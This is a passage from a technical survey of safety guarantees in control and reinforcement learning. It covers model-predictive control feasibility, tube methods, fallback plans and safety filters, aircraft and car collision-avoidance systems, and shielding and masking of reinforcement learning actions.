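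One way to keep the guarantee is to look far enough ahead. For the vehicle, this works only if it has a top speed, because the forecast it needs grows with its speed. Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann, in *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*, prove a general result for linear systems that some controller can stabilise, with quadratic costs and convex constraints. For any closed and bounded region inside the viable set that does not touch the set's edge, the controller works from everywhere in the region if the horizon is long enough. The required horizon depends on the region.

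Another way is to make ending outside the terminal set expensive. Rawlings and colleagues present a result that Limon and co-authors published in 2006, in which the controller multiplies the terminal cost by a factor $\beta \ge 1$ and drops the condition $x_N \in X_f$. Let $X_f$ contain the states with $V_f(x) \le a$, and suppose every step outside it costs at least $\delta$. The argument has three steps:

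1. Suppose the best plan ends outside $X_f$. Its terminal cost is then more than $\beta a$.
2. That plan cannot have passed through $X_f$ earlier. From a state in $X_f$, the local control rule could have finished the plan at a total cost of at most $\beta a$, which is cheaper.
3. So every step of the plan lies outside $X_f$, and the plan costs more than $N\delta + \beta a$.

Whenever the best plan has a cost of at most $N\delta + \beta a$, it therefore ends in $X_f$ without a constraint requiring it. Shift and append then applies, and the cost at the next step is no higher, so the guarantee still holds at that step. Increasing $\beta$ enlarges the region of starting states that qualify. The designer still needs a set $X_f$ with the right properties for the proof, even though the solver never uses it as a constraint. The plan must also satisfy any other state constraints throughout.

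A third option is to design the controller without a guarantee and then search for failures. *Recursive feasibility*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example of a linear controller whose optimisation problem becomes unsolvable when the limits on its actions are too tight. *Oops! I cannot do it again* (2012) develops a test for such failures using bilevel programming and Farkas' lemma. In a bilevel program, one optimisation problem contains another. Here the inner problem is the controller's own, which determines its action, and the outer problem is to find a state from which that action leads to an unsolvable problem.

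The vehicle with a two-step horizon and no terminal set has such a state at (8, 3). The planner's best plan begins by accelerating, which leads to (4, 4). From there, two more steps with speed changes $a_1$ and $a_2$ cover $8 + 2a_1 + a_2$ metres, so staying in front of the wall requires

$$2a_1 + a_2 \le -4.$$

The brake limits are $-a_1 \le 1$ and $-a_2 \le 1$. Adding twice the first and once the second to the inequality above gives $0 \le -1$, which is false, so no plan exists. By Farkas' lemma, whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of this kind proves it. The outer search can therefore look for weights that produce a contradiction instead of trying every plan. The lemma applies only to linear constraints, and failing to find a bad state proves that none exists only if the search is complete.

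### Tubes for bounded disturbances

All these arguments assume that the system ends up where the model predicted. Suppose the vehicle is at (3, 3), with exactly enough room to stop. It brakes, expecting to reach (1, 2), but slides one metre too far and reaches (0, 2). Even full braking would then carry it past the wall, so the shifted plan, which was admissible from the predicted state, is not admissible from the actual one.

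Some controllers tolerate small errors without any special design. *Inherently robust suboptimal nonlinear MPC* (Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright) proves that the suboptimal controller remains stable under sufficiently small disturbances and measurement errors, but the proof needs an additional continuity assumption when the state has hard constraints. *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016) notes that some forms of model-predictive control have no guaranteed robustness. A designer who knows the maximum size of the disturbances can do better by planning for them.

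Tube-based control separates the plan from the correction of errors. The controller plans for a nominal system without disturbances, whose state is $\bar x$ and whose action is $\bar u$. It applies the action

$$u = \bar u + K(x - \bar x)$$

to the real system, where $K$ is a fixed correction that pulls the real state $x$ back towards the nominal one. If the dynamics are linear, $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k$, the error $e = x - \bar x$ follows

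$$e_{k+1} = (A + BK)e_k + w_k.$$

The error does not depend on the plan. With a suitable $K$ and bounded disturbances, the error always stays in a bounded set $S$, so the real trajectory stays inside a tube of constant width around the nominal one.

Rawlings and colleagues illustrate this with $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k$, where $w$ lies between −1 and 1. If the controller follows a fixed list of actions, the largest possible error grows by 1 at every step. With a feedback gain of $K = -\tfrac12$, each step halves the old error before adding the new disturbance, so an error that starts at zero never exceeds 2. To keep the real state between −10 and 10, the plan must keep the nominal state between −8 and 8. The feedback correction can use up to 1 unit of control, so the plan must also leave that much in reserve.

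The nominal system has no disturbances, so the shift-and-append argument gives it recursive feasibility under the tightened constraints, provided the terminal set satisfies them too. The error remains in $S$, so the real system satisfies the original constraints. The designer computes the tightened constraints beforehand, so the controller needs little more computation at each step than an ordinary one.

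The margins can be large even when the disturbances are small. In another of the textbook's examples, a system's position, speed and control must each stay between −1 and 1, and disturbances of at most 0.1 act on the position and speed. With the textbook's choice of $K$, the nominal position must stay within about 0.45 of zero, the nominal speed within 0.70 and the nominal control within 0.75. If the disturbances were about twice as large, no nominal position would satisfy the tightened constraint.

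Designers can recover some of this loss. The error starts at zero and builds up gradually, so the controller can use narrower margins for the early steps of its first plan. It can also reset the nominal state at each step to the lowest-cost one whose tube still contains the real state. Rawlings and colleagues prove that this version also keeps recursive feasibility.

For nonlinear systems, the error usually depends on the plan, which makes the tube harder to compute. Fridovich-Keil plans with a simple model and uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to bound how far the real system can stray from the plan under worst-case disturbances. The bound grows with the speed of the planned motion and the size of the disturbances. In one simulation, a standard linear tracking controller left the tube and hit an obstacle, while the controller from the reachability calculation stayed inside. A small quadrotor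 also stayed well within its bound in a test flight around obstacles.

Tube methods need a bound on every disturbance, and the guarantee holds only while disturbances stay within their bounds. A gust stronger than the designer allowed for can push the system out of its tube, and the optimisation may then have no solution.

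## Fallback plans and the empty set

A planner that finds no admissible continuation still has to act at the next step, and the right action depends on why it found none.

### Why the set is empty

A planner that starts with an admissible plan can always extend it if the model is exact, the constraints stay fixed and the terminal set is control invariant. If the set of admissible plans is empty, one of these conditions has failed, the planner never had an admissible plan, or the solver has made an error. To find out which, the planner can store its last admissible plan and compare that plan's predictions with what happens.

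| Cause | Example with the vehicle and the wall | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | The vehicle slides a metre too far on one step | The state differs from the prediction, with no pattern over time |
| Model error | Worn brakes remove less speed than the model assumes | The state keeps differing in the same direction |
| Changed constraint | A barrier appears 2 metres in front of the wall | The state matches the prediction, but the stored plan breaks the new constraint |
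| Solver failure or timeout | A random search misses the only safe braking sequence | The state matches, and the stored plan still satisfies every constraint |
| Start outside the viable set | Someone switches the planner on at (4, 4) | There has never been an admissible plan |

One unexpected step is not enough to distinguish a disturbance from a model error, so the planner needs a record of many steps. Checking for a solver failure is easier. If the stored plan, extended by one safe action, still satisfies every constraint in simulation, the admissible set is not empty, even if the solver found no plan.

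Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues build a similar comparison into the safety test in *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*. If a plan passes, the rest of it must keep passing as long as the system behaves as the model allows, so if the rest later fails the test, something has happened that the model ruled out.

Timeouts are most likely in complicated situations, because the computation a self-driving car needs varies greatly with the number of road users around it. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff therefore start with a quick, cautious answer from a coarse model and refine it while time remains. If time runs out, the car may reject a safe manoeuvre, but it still has a valid answer.

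### What each response preserves

Following the rest of the last admissible plan satisfies every constraint, provided the system is where the plan predicted and the constraints have not changed, so it is the natural response when the solver fails. After a disturbance, it is safe only if the plan included a large enough margin.

A backup controller is a simple rule, such as full braking, that the designer has proved safe when it starts from any state in a known set. It reacts to the actual state, so it can handle a disturbance that makes the stored plan useless, as long as the system is still in that set. It keeps the system within its constraints but usually interrupts the task.

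If neither option is available, the planner can soften constraints in a fixed order of priority. It first minimises the violation of the most important constraint, then minimises the violation of the next without increasing the first. Suppose the vehicle is at (3, 3) and has three rules, in this order: stay in front of the wall, keep one metre away from it, and never brake twice in a row. Only full braking satisfies the most important rule, so the vehicle brakes three times and stops at the wall, breaking the other two rules.

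When no plan satisfies even the most important constraint, the planner can choose the plan that violates it least, as a penalty per metre does at (4, 4). Kouskoulas and colleagues generalise this by giving each safety test an adjustable parameter, which could be a required distance. If no plan passes at the normal setting, their controller chooses the plan that comes closest to passing.

Minimising the size of a violation can make it last longer. Suppose the wall is instead the near edge of a railway crossing 6 metres wide, and the vehicle is 4 metres away at speed 4. Under full braking it travels 6 metres, so it stops 2 metres onto the track and stays there. If it accelerates for two steps, it travels 5 metres and then another 6, so it spends only one step on the track. A planner that minimises the distance past the edge would brake and leave the vehicle in the path of the next train.

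### When stopping or handing over is unsafe

Stopping is safe only where the system can remain. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and it may be unsafe for a car to stay in the middle of a junction. *Delayed-Decision Motion Planning in the Presence of Multiple Predictions* (Isele, Añon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who will probably walk straight on but has a 20% chance of crossing the road. Ignoring that chance is reckless, but braking in the middle of the junction may confuse and endanger other drivers. The paper's planner slows the car just enough that it can still stop if the pedestrian turns, which keeps a safe response to both futures available. If a collision becomes unavoidable, a separate system tries to reduce the harm.

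Handing over to a person takes time. If the vehicle coasts at speed 5 for two steps before a driver reacts, it covers 10 metres, and the driver needs another 10 to stop. The planner must therefore hand over at least 20 metres from the wall. It also needs a fallback in case the driver doesn't respond.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter keeps a fallback plan ready while another controller, such as a learned one or a human driver, does the task. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe this procedure:

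1. The controller proposes an action.
2. The filter searches for a backup trajectory of $N$ steps that satisfies every constraint and ends in a terminal set. It picks the trajectory whose first action is closest to the proposal.
3. If the search succeeds, the filter executes that first action and stores the rest. The proposal passes unchanged if a backup trajectory exists from the state it leads to.
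4. If the search fails, the filter shortens the horizon by one step for each step since the last success and searches again. If the model is exact, the rest of the stored trajectory is always a solution.
5. Once the stored trajectory has run out, the system is in the terminal set, and a controller known to be safe from there takes over.

Suppose a controller proposes full acceleration at every step from (8, 3), and the filter looks for ways to stop within four steps. The filter replaces the proposals with coast, brake, coast, brake, brake, and the vehicle stops exactly at the wall. If the solver fails after the first step, the filter follows its stored trajectory instead, and the vehicle brakes three times and stops 2 metres short of the wall.

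The search can fail even when the solver works perfectly, because Wabersich and Zeilinger do not require the terminal set to be control invariant. The system may leave the set as long as it stays safe afterwards. For the vehicle, all positions in front of the wall at speed 1 would qualify as a terminal set, with full braking as the controller. A vehicle touching the wall at speed 1 is in this set and can stop in time, but no further plan can end in the set without passing the wall. Step 5 covers this case.

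When the model is learned from data, the backup trajectory has to keep a margin from every limit and avoid states where the model is too uncertain. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) without leaving the range from −60 to 185 degrees. With their settings, the margins grow from 2% of each limit one step ahead to 38% at the end of the 20-step plan. After eight attempts of 70 steps each, the learning controller with the safety filter had brought the pendulum upright without breaking the limits, which the same controller did break without the filter. The filter also intervened less often as the model improved.

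The filter provably satisfies all constraints at every step with a chosen probability if three conditions hold. A backup trajectory must exist at the start, feedback must be able to keep the system close to its planned path, and the model's error must have a sufficiently small bound that holds throughout with that same probability. The test used a pendulum with only two state variables, and simulations guided the choice of margins, so it gives little evidence of how easily a designer could establish these conditions for a complex machine.

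Small departures from the model can still make the filter fail. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a second optimisation problem with softened constraints. This problem always has a solution, which steers the system back towards the states from which the original filter works. This helps when the violation is reversible, as when a room has become too cold, but not when it is irreversible, as in a crash.

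### Model predictive shielding

Model predictive shielding uses a fixed backup policy instead of searching for a new backup trajectory. Before each action, it predicts the next state and simulates the backup policy from there. If the simulation reaches a state where the system can safely stay, the system takes the learned action. Otherwise, it follows the backup policy. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, notes that any kind of policy can serve as the backup, even a learned one.

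The check rejects states from which the backup policy would fail but a better policy could stay safe. The backup policy also ignores the task. A robot heading for an obstacle may brake, set off towards it and brake again, even though it could have steered round the obstacle.

Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the check but change what happens when the learned action fails it. A planner searches a few steps ahead for the actions that earn the most reward, including the learned policy's estimate of the reward after those steps. The backup policy must still be able to bring the system to safety from every state along the way. If the planner finds no such actions, the backup policy acts as before.

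They compared the two versions on 13 simulated tasks, eight of them with moving obstacles, and averaged the results over five training runs. The table shows four of those eight. "Interventions" is the number of times per episode that the shield replaced an action, and "reward" is the total per episode at the end of training.

| Task and robot | Interventions, standard | Interventions, dynamic | Reward, standard | Reward, dynamic |
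|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, steered by acceleration | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| One rotating wall with a gap, steered by acceleration | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two thick rotating walls, steered by acceleration | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles, two driven wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |

In these results, the standard version averaged 90.4 interventions over all eight tasks and the dynamic version averaged 21.3, a reduction of 76%. The paper's text gives the averages as 124.1 and 24.7, which do not match its table. The standard version often intervened more as training went on, because the learned policy headed more directly for the goal and ran into the same obstacles. On the five tasks without moving obstacles, both versions rarely or never intervened, and on one of them the standard version earned slightly more reward.

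The safety guarantee in both versions comes from the backup policy, so better planning affects only the reward. The guarantee requires a perfect, deterministic model. When the shield intervened, the planner took an average of 0.4 seconds per step, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels more than 5 metres. Banerjee and colleagues expect faster code to reduce this time, but the search grows exponentially with the number of steps.

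### Automatic pull-ups on fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American fighter aircraft checks whether the aircraft can still pull up before it hits the ground. If the last chance to pull up is about to pass, the system does so automatically. It waits that long because fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it made its first save by pulling an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack a fraction of a second before impact.

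This fallback works even when the pilot cannot take over. Popular Science reports two cases over Nevada in which pilots lost consciousness under high acceleration. The system pulled the aircraft up from about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and about 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and helped complete it. Defence Blog notes that pilots can also override the system.

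Counts of saves vary with the date and the aircraft included. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* gives 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The laboratory also states that 75% of F-16 fatalities occur when pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

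The saves are strong evidence that the manoeuvre works in service, since an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up. But calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many times the aircraft needed saving, including the times the system failed or a pilot overrode it. Counting saves also leaves out unnecessary pull-ups, which could interrupt a mission.

### Fail-safe trajectories for cars

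In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff let any planner propose a trajectory for a car based on what other road users will most likely do. Their system then computes every place those road users could legally reach. It finds the latest point on the proposed trajectory from which the car could still escape, and attaches an escape manoeuvre there. The car may execute the new trajectory only if this succeeds. Otherwise it continues with its previous verified trajectory, including the escape. Since the car starts at a standstill, it always has a verified trajectory to follow.

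The escape must end where the car can stay safe indefinitely, for example at a sufficient distance behind the car ahead. If that car can brake at least as hard as the following one, the required distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v_b^2}{2a_b} + v\delta.$$

Here $v$ and $a$ are the following car's speed and maximum braking, $v_b$ and $a_b$ are those of the car ahead, and $\delta$ is the reaction time. With the experiment's values of $a = 4$ and $a_b = 5$ metres per second squared and $\delta = 0.3$ seconds, a car travelling at 13.9 metres per second must stay at least 18.3 metres behind one travelling at 10. The following car can also avoid a collision by swerving into another lane, sometimes when it is already too late to brake.

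Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one, they gave it a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side, but the car still stopped just short of a foam vehicle. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder.

They also applied the check to recordings of a human driving a 17-kilometre route near Munich. In the drive with the most interventions, the check failed in 101 of 6,157 attempts, or 1.64%. They examined each failure by hand:

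| Cause | Failures | Was the situation unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 | No |
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Solver error | 14 | No |
| Vehicle leaving the mapped area | 7 | No |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Yes |

More than half of the failures were false alarms, mostly because the system did not know who had priority and so assumed that oncoming cars might turn across the BMW's path. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

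The recordings show how often the system would have intervened, but not what would have happened next, because the human kept control. The driving experiments used simulated or foam road users in simple scenes. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call this guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car will not cause a crash, though one may still happen if another driver breaks the law.

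### Safe and safeable advisories in ACAS X

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system for large aircraft that issues advisories telling pilots to change or limit their vertical speed. It chooses each advisory using a table of scores computed in advance. The scores penalize near-collisions heavily and advisories slightly, so the system can accept some added risk in exchange for fewer alerts. It is therefore close to a predict-then-evaluate planner, with most of the evaluation done beforehand.

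Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, checked the advisories in an aircraft collision-avoidance table against a separate proof. The table divides the possible situations into 29,212,664 regions, too many to verify directly. So they worked out where each advisory would keep the aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, then compared the results with the table.

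An advisory is safe if following it indefinitely prevents a near-collision. It is safeable if a later advisory can still correct it in time. Suppose another aircraft is above and slowly descending. "Do not climb" allows the pilot to stay level, which would eventually lead to a near-collision, but the system may still have time to order a descent. Similarly, coasting at (8, 3) is safeable, while accelerating is neither safe nor safeable. A system that accepts safeable advisories can give milder instructions, but the aircraft is safe only if the correction arrives in time and the pilot follows it.

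Kouskoulas and colleagues use the same idea to decide when a backup controller must take over. They divide states into four regions:

- In a safeable state, the main controller can act freely until the next decision and the backup can still guarantee safety afterwards. At speed 5, the vehicle is in this region from 21 metres, where it may still accelerate.
- In a critical state, the backup must act now. At speed 5, this region runs from 10 to just under 21 metres.
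- In an unsafe state, no plan can guarantee safety, but the system may be lucky. A vehicle that can stop only if the road is dry is in this region.
- In a fail state, a violation has happened or is unavoidable.

They built such a backup for ACAS X. It allows for the pilot's reaction time, so the critical region begins earlier. Jeannin and colleagues use a model that gives pilots up to 5 seconds to respond to a first advisory and 3 seconds to respond to a strengthened one. Two aircraft closing at 1,000 knots, the top of the range they consider, get about 2.6 kilometres closer in 5 seconds.

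Jeannin and colleagues found situations where the advice from the version they examined conflicted with their proof, which can help the developers correct that advice. Where the two agree, the guarantee still depends on the pilot responding as modelled, the other aircraft holding its vertical speed, and the relative horizontal velocity staying constant. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, argue that such restrictions limit the guarantee in real encounters. They instead let the other aircraft make its own decisions, and prove conditions under which the pilot always has some manoeuvre that prevents a collision.

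## Putting the check into reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by acting, receiving rewards, and adjusting the policy to earn more of them. An untrained policy acts almost at random, so without a check it will break constraints during training and may keep breaking them afterwards. A designer can put the check in the reward, in the learning rule, or between the policy and the system it controls.

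### A violation budget and a constraint at every step

The conventional way to include safety is a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model in which the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. The constrained version adds a cost $c$ for violations and limits the expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le b$$

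The learner looks for the policy that earns the most reward within the budget $b$. Suppose that a crash counts as 1 against the budget and ends the episode (one run of the task), with no discounting. A budget of 0.1 then permits a crash in one episode out of ten.

Maximising reward also leads the learner to use the whole budget. For example, if the vehicle starts 8 metres from the wall at speed 3, in episodes of three steps that continue past the wall, it earns one point per metre, and each step past the wall counts as one violation. The best plan without a violation earns 8 points, and the best plan with one violation earns 13. With a budget of 0.1 violations per episode, the optimal policy picks the second plan, and so crashes, in a tenth of all episodes, and it earns 8.5 points on average.

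Discounting loosens the limit further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at step 100 counts as 0.37, so the same budget permits crashes in 27% of episodes. A crash at step 230 or later counts as less than 0.1, so a policy that crashes that late in every episode can satisfy the constraint.

A hard constraint has a different form:

$$\Pr[h(s_t) \le 0 \text{ for all } t] = 1$$

*Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "state-wise constrained" for problems that limit the cost of each transition. Oh and colleagues note that this formulation and the budget formulation are equivalent when the budget is exactly zero. A budget works much better for costs that add up harmlessly, such as wear or energy use, than for crashes.

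### Where the check can go

| Place for the check | What the designer has to supply | What it ensures |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | A signal when a violation happens | Nothing at any particular step |
| Limit on each policy update | The same signal and a budget | Expected cost close to the budget |
| Mask before the choice | All admissible actions in the current state | The constraint at every step |
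| Replacement after the choice | A test for the proposed action and one safe alternative | The constraint at every step |
| Projection after the choice | A way to find the nearest admissible action | The constraint at every step |
| Action mapping | A test that works for any state and action | Fewer violations, without a guarantee |

The guarantees in the table for masks, replacement and projection require an accurate test of which actions keep the system viable.

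A fixed penalty has the weaknesses described earlier, so many methods adjust it during training, raising it while the policy exceeds its budget and lowering it when the policy is under budget. In *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) argue that this approach, known as the Lagrangian method, is slow because in theory the learner has to solve a whole reinforcement learning problem after each adjustment. They add that the method can be expected to produce a good policy only at the end of training, and that both reward and violations tend to oscillate until then.

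Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and co-authors published in 2017, puts the limit into the learning rule. It changes the policy in small steps. At each step, it approximates the expected cost near the current policy with a linear function and looks for the best small change that keeps this approximation within the limit. A randomly initialised policy may be so far over the limit that no small change is enough. CPO then works only on reducing the cost, and doesn't train the policy on the task until the policy meets the limit.

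Penalties and update limits need no model of the dynamics, so they are practical where mistakes do little harm. But the learner discovers that an action violates a constraint by taking it. To prevent the first violation, the designer needs prior knowledge of how the system behaves.

### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the methods that use such knowledge by how they handle unsafe actions. Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Replacement lets the policy choose freely, then swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one, such as a random safe action or the output of a fail-safe controller. Projection swaps an unsafe choice for the closest safe action.

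Suppose an untrained policy at (8, 3) accelerates half of the time, coasts 30% of the time and brakes 20% of the time. Accelerating leads to a dead end, while the other two actions are safe. Each method turns these probabilities into different behaviour:

| Method | Accelerate | Coast | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Mask | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 0% | 55% | 45% |
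| Replacement by full braking | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Projection | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The mask sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest in proportion. Projection moves all of the unsafe probability to the edge of the safe set, so the learner tries borderline actions far more often than others. This can leave it with few safe options. For example, coasting from (8, 3) leads to (5, 3), where only braking is safe. Krasowski and colleagues also found in their experiments that a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly shrank the set of safe actions.

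To build a mask, the designer must test every action in the current state, so the work grows with the number of actions. If the test can confirm only one or two actions, the learner has too little to choose from. Replacement only has to test the proposed action and keep one safe action ready. Projection has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and small numerical errors can leave that problem without a solution.

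The methods also differ in what the learner can infer from its experience. With a mask, the learner always executes the action its policy chose. A learner that estimates the value of each action must also apply the mask when it looks ahead, or it will credit a state with rewards from actions it can never take there.

With replacement or projection, the policy may propose one action while the system executes another. Suppose the policy proposes to accelerate, the check substitutes coasting, and the vehicle earns 3 points. The learner can record any of the following:

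- Accelerating earned 3 points.
- Accelerating earned 3 points minus a penalty for the intervention.
- Coasting earned 3 points.
- Both of the last two.

### Shielding before and after the choice

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) built the check, which they call a shield, in both positions. The designer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "at the next step", and supplies a coarse model of everything the environment might do. An algorithm treats the rules and the model as a game against the environment and finds the states from which the system can always avoid breaking a rule. The shield permits exactly the actions that keep the system in these states whatever the environment does, so it is a robust check in the sense used earlier.

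One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second. Whether it is open or closed, 0 to 1 litres flow out per second. Each time the valve opens or closes, it has to stay that way for three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield blocks opening it above 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by 3 litres before it can reopen, so the shield keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

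At 95 litres with the valve closed, a shield placed before the learner allows it only one action, keeping the valve closed. A shield placed after the learner overrides its choice only if it tries to open the valve. This second kind of shield also works with a finished policy whose designer never planned for one. According to *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), the second shield needs no more information than the first, because it can pick one of the actions that the first would have allowed.

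If the shield comes after the learner, it has to stay in place when training ends. If the learner receives the ordinary reward for a replaced action, training doesn't discourage it from proposing that action again. Even if it receives a penalty, its final policy may still include some unsafe actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues also let the learner submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. In a simulated grid with a moving opponent, the learner that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for the unsafe ones found the best route. Learners that submitted a single action or received penalties learned a worse route. In a driving simulation, an unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded one learned faster and never crashed. In the video game Seaquest, the shield enforced its rules without changing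 the score.

These tests compare shielded with unshielded learning, but they do not show whether the shield works better before or after the agent chooses an action. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports that, in at least some of its simulations, agents shielded before the choice outperformed agents shielded after it. The simulations included a bouncing ball and an oil pump.

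More recent work has made shields easier to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a toolkit that automatically generates the formal model of a grid world and computes the shield once, before training. The demonstration compares masked and unmasked versions of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, over five runs each. It uses two grids, one where the agent can slip into lava and one where an adversary hunts it. The designer can set a threshold for the risk that the shield allows, which makes the check probabilistic. Small grids like these are the easiest case for a shield because a computer can examine every state.

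### A controlled comparison

Krasowski and colleagues used the same safety test, a control invariant set, for all three kinds of intervention, so that differences in the results came from the interventions. They used two simulated tasks, five learning algorithms and ten training runs per combination. In the harder task, a drone that moves in a vertical plane has to hover at a target while random disturbances push it. The table shows the average reward of the trained policies for three of the algorithms when the learner recorded the proposed action without a penalty. Values closer to zero are better.

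| Algorithm | No check | Mask | Random replacement | Fail-safe replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.34 |

No checked policy violated the constraint. The unchecked TD3 and continuous PPO policies had violation rates of 0.95 and 0.94 even after training, and they received far less reward than any checked policy. Discrete PPO learned to hover safely without the check and received slightly more reward than its checked versions. The rewards of those checked versions have standard deviations of about 0.15, so the smaller differences in reward mean little.

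Averaged over all five algorithms, random replacement achieved higher reward than masking or projection and intervened less often, but the ranking varied by algorithm. For continuous actions, the mask could represent the safe set only as a box centred on the full range of actions, which excludes many safe actions when the real set has another shape. The result is therefore weak evidence against masking in general, and Krasowski and colleagues found that masks work well with discrete actions.

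The data recorded for learning mattered as much as the kind of intervention. With discrete PPO and fail-safe replacement, a constant penalty for each intervention reduced interventions from 41% of steps to 1% and improved the reward from −0.34 to −0.19. With random replacement, recording the executed action instead of the proposed one raised interventions from 2% to 82% and lowered the reward from −0.13 to −0.42. Replacement actions violate PPO's assumption that its data come from its current policy.

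Penalties helped here, but in the grid experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, penalised learners found worse routes. In principle, a penalty for interventions need not make the policy worse, because the policy can avoid the penalty by proposing the safe action itself. But the penalty can push a learner that explores at random away from the edge of the safe set, and the best route may run along that edge.

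These results date from 2022 and come from a pendulum and a drone with six state variables. They make replacement with a small penalty a reasonable starting point for a designer, but they don't show which method will work best on a larger system.

### Learning feasibility first

A mask is hard to build for continuous actions, because there are infinitely many to test. Action mapping replaces it with a neural network that has learned to produce safe actions. *Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions* (2023) describes the network, and Theile and colleagues combine it with a learner that pursues a goal. Training has two stages:

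1. A feasibility policy receives a state and an arbitrary code $z$, and outputs an action. A feasibility model tests whether the action is safe and leaves a way to stay safe afterwards. Training rewards the network for covering all safe actions evenly and for producing few unsafe ones.
2. An objective policy learns the task by choosing $z$ instead of choosing the action directly.

The first stage needs no interaction with the real environment, and the designer can reuse its result for any task with the same constraints. If the first stage worked perfectly, the second is ordinary reinforcement learning without constraints. Action mapping spreads the codes over the whole safe set, whereas projection would send many different unsafe proposals to the same action on its boundary.

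The first stage usually can't work perfectly. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right but not go straight on. An ordinary network's output changes gradually as $z$ moves from a code for "left" to a code for "right", so some codes in between steer the robot into the obstacle. Theile and colleagues chose their training objective as a compromise between reaching separate groups of safe actions and avoiding the unsafe actions between them.

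Action mapping is not meant to guarantee safety. It uses the feasibility model to speed up learning, even when the model is only approximate. It outperformed Lagrangian methods and projection in tests on a robot arm among obstacles and on path planning for a vehicle. Its advantage was clearest in path planning, where the feasibility model was approximate. A designer who needs a guarantee can still add a check after the network that replaces infeasible actions.

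### Improving the policy region by region

Some methods learn which states are safe while learning the task. In reachability-constrained learning, the learner estimates a Hamilton-Jacobi function, the worst constraint value that will occur under the current policy, and requires it to stay at or below zero. Unlike a budget on a total, this condition permits no violation. But many of these methods enforce it with an adjustable penalty, so they oscillate as the Lagrangian method does.

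The feasible policy iteration of Yang and colleagues avoids this by treating safe and unsafe states differently. Each round has three steps:

1. Calculate the long-term reward of the current policy in every state.
2. Identify the policy's feasible region, meaning the states from which it never breaks the constraint.
3. Inside this region, choose the action with the most long-term reward among those that keep the system in the region. Outside it, ignore reward and choose the action that most reduces a measure of infeasibility, for example by delaying the first violation.

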